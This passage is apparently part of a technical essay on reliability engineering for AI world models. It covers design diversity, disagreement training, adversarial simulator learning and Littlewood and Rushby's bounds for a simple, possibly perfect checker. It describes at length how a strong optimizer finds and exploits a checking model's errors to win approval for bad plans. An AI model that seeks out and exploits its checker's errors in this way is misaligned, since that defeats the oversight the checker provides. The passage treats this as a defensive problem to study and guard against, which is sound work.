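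Feldt ran all 435 programs on 10,000 combinations of aircraft mass and speed, then calculated how often two programs would fail together.

| Design decisions that differed | Average rate of joint failure |
|---|---|
| None | 5.09% |
| One | 4.82% |
| Two | 4.76% |

Forcing two decisions to differ reduced joint failures by about 6 percent, and even this may overstate the benefit. If Feldt squared each method's estimated failure rates, as his description suggests, the top row pairs every program with itself one time in 15, which raises that row's joint failure rate.

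The choice of method mattered more than how much the methods differed. Joint failure rates for pairs from a single method ranged from 3.71 to 6.36 percent, and the best of these pairs had a lower rate than any pair that differed in one decision. Littlewood and Miller's theory predicts that every more diverse pair will do better than every less diverse one if equally diverse pairs are equally good. Equally diverse pairs were not equally good here, and the strict ordering held in at most one of 42 comparisons.

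These differences were mild because one search procedure produced all the programs and one simulator graded them. Larger differences have had larger effects. Examples include using a different language model in the coding experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, and training image classifiers on different data with a different objective.

A second version can be useful even if it has fewer functions than the first. Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment, with software built to commercial standards, in which such a version masked about 70 percent of the first version's failures. They add that the cost of a second version is hard to compare with the cost of making a single version equally reliable through more testing, which may be even higher.

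Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, an important defence against such mistakes. Forced diversity can't remove them if both teams receive the same requirements. The Shape of Code notes that people often blame a shared specification when teams make the same mistakes, but its author knows of no published study of how much the specification contributes.

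### Training models to disagree

A developer who trains several neural networks together can reward them for making different predictions. Yong Liu and Xin Yao introduced a method of this kind, called negative correlation learning, in 1999. It subtracts a bonus for disagreement from the usual training error. Averaged over the networks, the quantity to minimize is

average of (fᵢ − t)² − κ × average of (fᵢ − f̄)²,

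where fᵢ is one network's prediction, f̄ is the average prediction, t is the true value and κ sets the size of the bonus. By Krogh and Vedelsby's formula, this equals

(f̄ − t)² + (1 − κ) × ambiguity.

With κ = 0, each network trains on its own. With κ = 1, training scores only the average of their predictions, so two networks that predict 0 and 100 for a plan worth 50 get a perfect score.

A negative error correlation would be useful in a checking model, which would then underrate the plans that the planning model overrates. But the training produces this correlation only on inputs with known outcomes, and an optimizer tends to find exploits on other inputs. The method also requires one team to train both models together, so a mistake in that team's data or code can affect both.

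For large networks, a bonus for disagreement can do harm even on ordinary inputs. Taiga Abe and colleagues tested nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023). Encouraging disagreement could improve ensembles of small networks but made ensembles of large ones worse, while discouraging it often did no damage. A likely reason is that a large network already gets nearly every training example right, so two of them can disagree on an example only if at least one becomes less accurate. Abe and colleagues studied combined predictions, not vetoes, so their results don't show how well such networks would check optimized plans.

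It makes more sense to encourage disagreement where the data don't settle the answer. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn train a network with several outputs that must agree on examples with known answers but disagree on unlabelled examples from a new setting. A few labels from the new setting then show which output to trust. For the braking models, this method could produce two forecasts for a cold road, one of 25 metres and one much longer, and a single braking test could show which is closer. But somebody has to think to include cold roads in the unlabelled examples.

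### Finding a model's errors before an optimizer does

Instead of waiting for exploits, a team can search for them. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat training as a game between a world model and a policy. The policy tries to make the gap between its predicted and real scores as large as possible, and training adjusts the model to make that largest gap small:

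min over models M̂ of max over policies π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|.

Here V_π(M) is the policy's real score and V_π(M̂) is its predicted score.

Searching through all policies for the largest gap is difficult, so Dann and colleagues replace it with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A policy acts in the real environment, and its reward at each step is the model's error there, measured as the distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state. Let E* be the largest total error that any policy can collect, with later steps discounted by γ. If moving the next state by one unit changes the expected future score by at most L, then

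largest gap in score ≤ γ × L × E*.

Suppose γ is 0.99, each metre changes the score by at most 10 points, and no policy can accumulate more than half a metre of error. The model's score for any policy is then off by at most 4.95 points. The theorem gives only an upper limit, although Dann and colleagues call this a duality, because a policy can accumulate large errors in details that barely affect the score.

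The method alternates between running a policy that seeks out situations the model predicts badly and retraining the model on what happened there. This matters because if a plan spends half its time in situations that make up a thousandth of the data, the model's average error on that plan can be up to 500 times its average error on the data.

Dann and colleagues tested the approach on five simulated control tasks whose training data underrepresented difficult situations, such as a foot hitting the ground. Prediction error in those situations fell by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, error in the difficult situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but average error over all situations rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The comparison model trained only on the original data, so some of the improvement may come simply from having new data on the difficult situations.

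In a fairer comparison, both methods collected a million steps of data, and new policies then trained entirely inside the resulting models. Policies trained with the error-seeking method came close to the best possible score on all four tasks, while those trained with the ordinary method failed on three.

The "real" environment in all these experiments was a simulator, so a policy could seek out problematic situations without damaging anything. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that the approach requires being able to choose which samples to collect in the real environment. On a physical robot, that means deliberately putting the robot in the situations its developers understand least.

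### Why a repaired checking model needs a new test

It makes sense to repair the planning model using recordings of the exploits an optimizer finds, as Amigo and colleagues did with their box-lifting robot. Giving the same recordings to the checking model's team is more questionable.

Suppose the planning model has 20 kinds of exploit, and the checking model approves eight of them. A search finds ten of the 20, including four that the checking model approves. The team runs the plans and retrains both models on the recorded failures. Both models now predict these failures correctly, so the checking model's false acceptance rate is zero when tested on the same ten kinds.

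The next search can't use those ten kinds, so it finds the other ten. Unless the repairs carry over to them, the checking model approves four of them, and its false acceptance rate is still 40 percent. The first search determined which errors the team corrected, so the checking model is no longer independent of that search. The two models also now share training data, which they may not have done before.

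The repair still improved the checking model, which now rejects four kinds of bad plan that it used to approve. But its improvement on those plans is little evidence of how it will do on the next ones. It is safer for the checking team to run its own error-seeking policy against its own model and not share the results with the planning team. This requires a second set of risky trials, and neither search will find errors in situations where nobody is willing to run the system.

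### A checker that may be perfect

The methods above try to make two imperfect models fail on different plans. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) instead propose making the second system so simple that it may never fail. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so its builders might be able to make that claim.

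Here, a system is perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates, even if it has other defects. Let p_A be the probability that the complex system A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple system B is imperfect.

If B is perfect, the two can't fail together. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does. Therefore

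P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).

B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B, present or absent on every demand. Once p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A fails on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, their product is 0.00001, so A and B both fail on at most one demand in 100,000. Two ordinary failure rates can't be multiplied this way if some demands are harder than others.

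Now let A be the planning model and B a simple checking model. A fails when it approves a bad plan, and B is perfect if it never does. A strong enough optimizer makes p_A close to 1, so the bound becomes

P(false acceptance) ≤ 1 × p_B = p_B.

The search has removed all the protection that the planning model provided, raising the bound from one in 100,000 to one in 100. The bound can't rise any further, because a perfect checker has no errors for an optimizer to exploit. But if a checking model approves 1 percent of ordinary bad plans, a strong search could raise its false acceptance rate to nearly 100 percent.

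The 1 percent is the chance that the checker has a relevant fault, in which case it might approve every bad plan it receives. Over a thousand bad plans, the chance of any false acceptance is therefore still at most 1 percent. If the checker instead had an independent 1 percent chance of approving each bad plan, it would almost certainly approve at least one.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that an assessor's beliefs about the two systems may still be linked. For example, failures of A might suggest that its developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also cast doubt on B. When p_A is 1, this link no longer complicates the multiplication, but p_B still has to include the doubt about B.

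Littlewood and Rushby use a separate probability, C, for misunderstandings and other causes that make both systems fail. The bound is then C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B. They suggest a value of 0.00001 for C in well-designed protection systems, but such a low value is hard to justify for world models. If there is a 5 percent chance that both teams have misunderstood what makes a plan safe, the bound for an optimized plan is about 6 percent, and most of it comes from C.

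Estimating p_B is also difficult. Proofs and tests without failures can support a low value, and Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 0.01 to 0.0001 credible, though they admit that nobody has much experience making such estimates. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the record of similar systems already in operation, but world-model checkers have little such record. A single relevant failure in the final tests disproves the claim of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby say the builders must then replace the whole system, because fixing one fault doesn't show that it was the only one.

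### Rejecting what the checker cannot predict

A world model can't plausibly be expected to forecast everything perfectly. Littlewood and Rushby warn that even a program that implements its rule perfectly can fail if the rule fits the world badly. In 1997 the crew of an American Airlines Airbus was trying to recover from a series of stalls when the cockpit displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, and a monitoring program had correctly followed its rule of treating such readings as faulty data and triggering a reset.

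A checking model can be held to a narrower standard, that it never approves a bad plan. It can be inaccurate and still meet this standard if all its errors are cautious. For the braking car, such a checker could assume the worst grip on any road where the car is allowed to drive. If that grip lets the car slow by only 1 metre per second every second, the checker requires 200 metres of clear road at 20 metres per second in all weather. It never approves a plan that fails to stop the car in time, provided that the actual grip is never worse than assumed.

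The checker rejects many good plans. With 50 metres of clear road, it allows at most 10 metres per second, while a car on dry asphalt could stop within that distance from 28. It refuses every plan between those speeds, and in warm, dry weather nearly all of them are good.

Caution restricts long plans the most. A cautious checker has to calculate every outcome that its uncertainty allows and approve a plan only if all of them are acceptable. If a robot's position is known to within 1 millimetre and the uncertainty grows by 10 percent per step, it reaches 12 centimetres after 50 steps and nearly 14 metres after 100. For a robot that acts 50 times a second, the checker's predictions are therefore useful for only one or two seconds ahead. Such a checker can approve short movements that end in a safe position but may have to reject any plan for walking across a room.

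The checking model must also return no answer in situations its rules don't cover, unlike Rovai's satellite pipeline, which treated unrecognized status codes as "in orbit". Explicit limits on speed, temperature or joint angle can identify these situations and are easier to verify than a learned estimate of uncertainty. The learned estimate isn't safe to rely on, since the five output heads in Singh's audit could all be wrong with high confidence.

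Developers can recover some good plans by building separate checkers for narrow conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a braking system designed only for forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. On roads known to be dry, a braking checker might assume a minimum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and require only 33 metres of clear road at 20 metres per second. But the system must then detect whether the road is dry, and a mistake can cause a false acceptance. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that guards for physical systems often need machine learning to perceive their surroundings, which reintroduces a part that nobody can plausibly call perfect.

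Frequent refusals also tempt people to weaken the veto. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer controlling the fuel pumps kept its commands from reaching them. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which would have revealed the problem earlier and seems unlikely to cause many false alarms.

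Developers can let the optimizer search directly for plans that a conservative checker will approve, which can offset some of the lost plans. They can't safely do this with an ordinary checking model. The bound p_B already assumes that an imperfect checker approves every bad plan it receives, so it holds even if the optimizer has full access to the checker and can try again after each refusal. The bound covers only the property that the checker tests. For example, a checker that tests only whether a car stops in time can approve a plan in which the car stops so suddenly that the car behind hits it.
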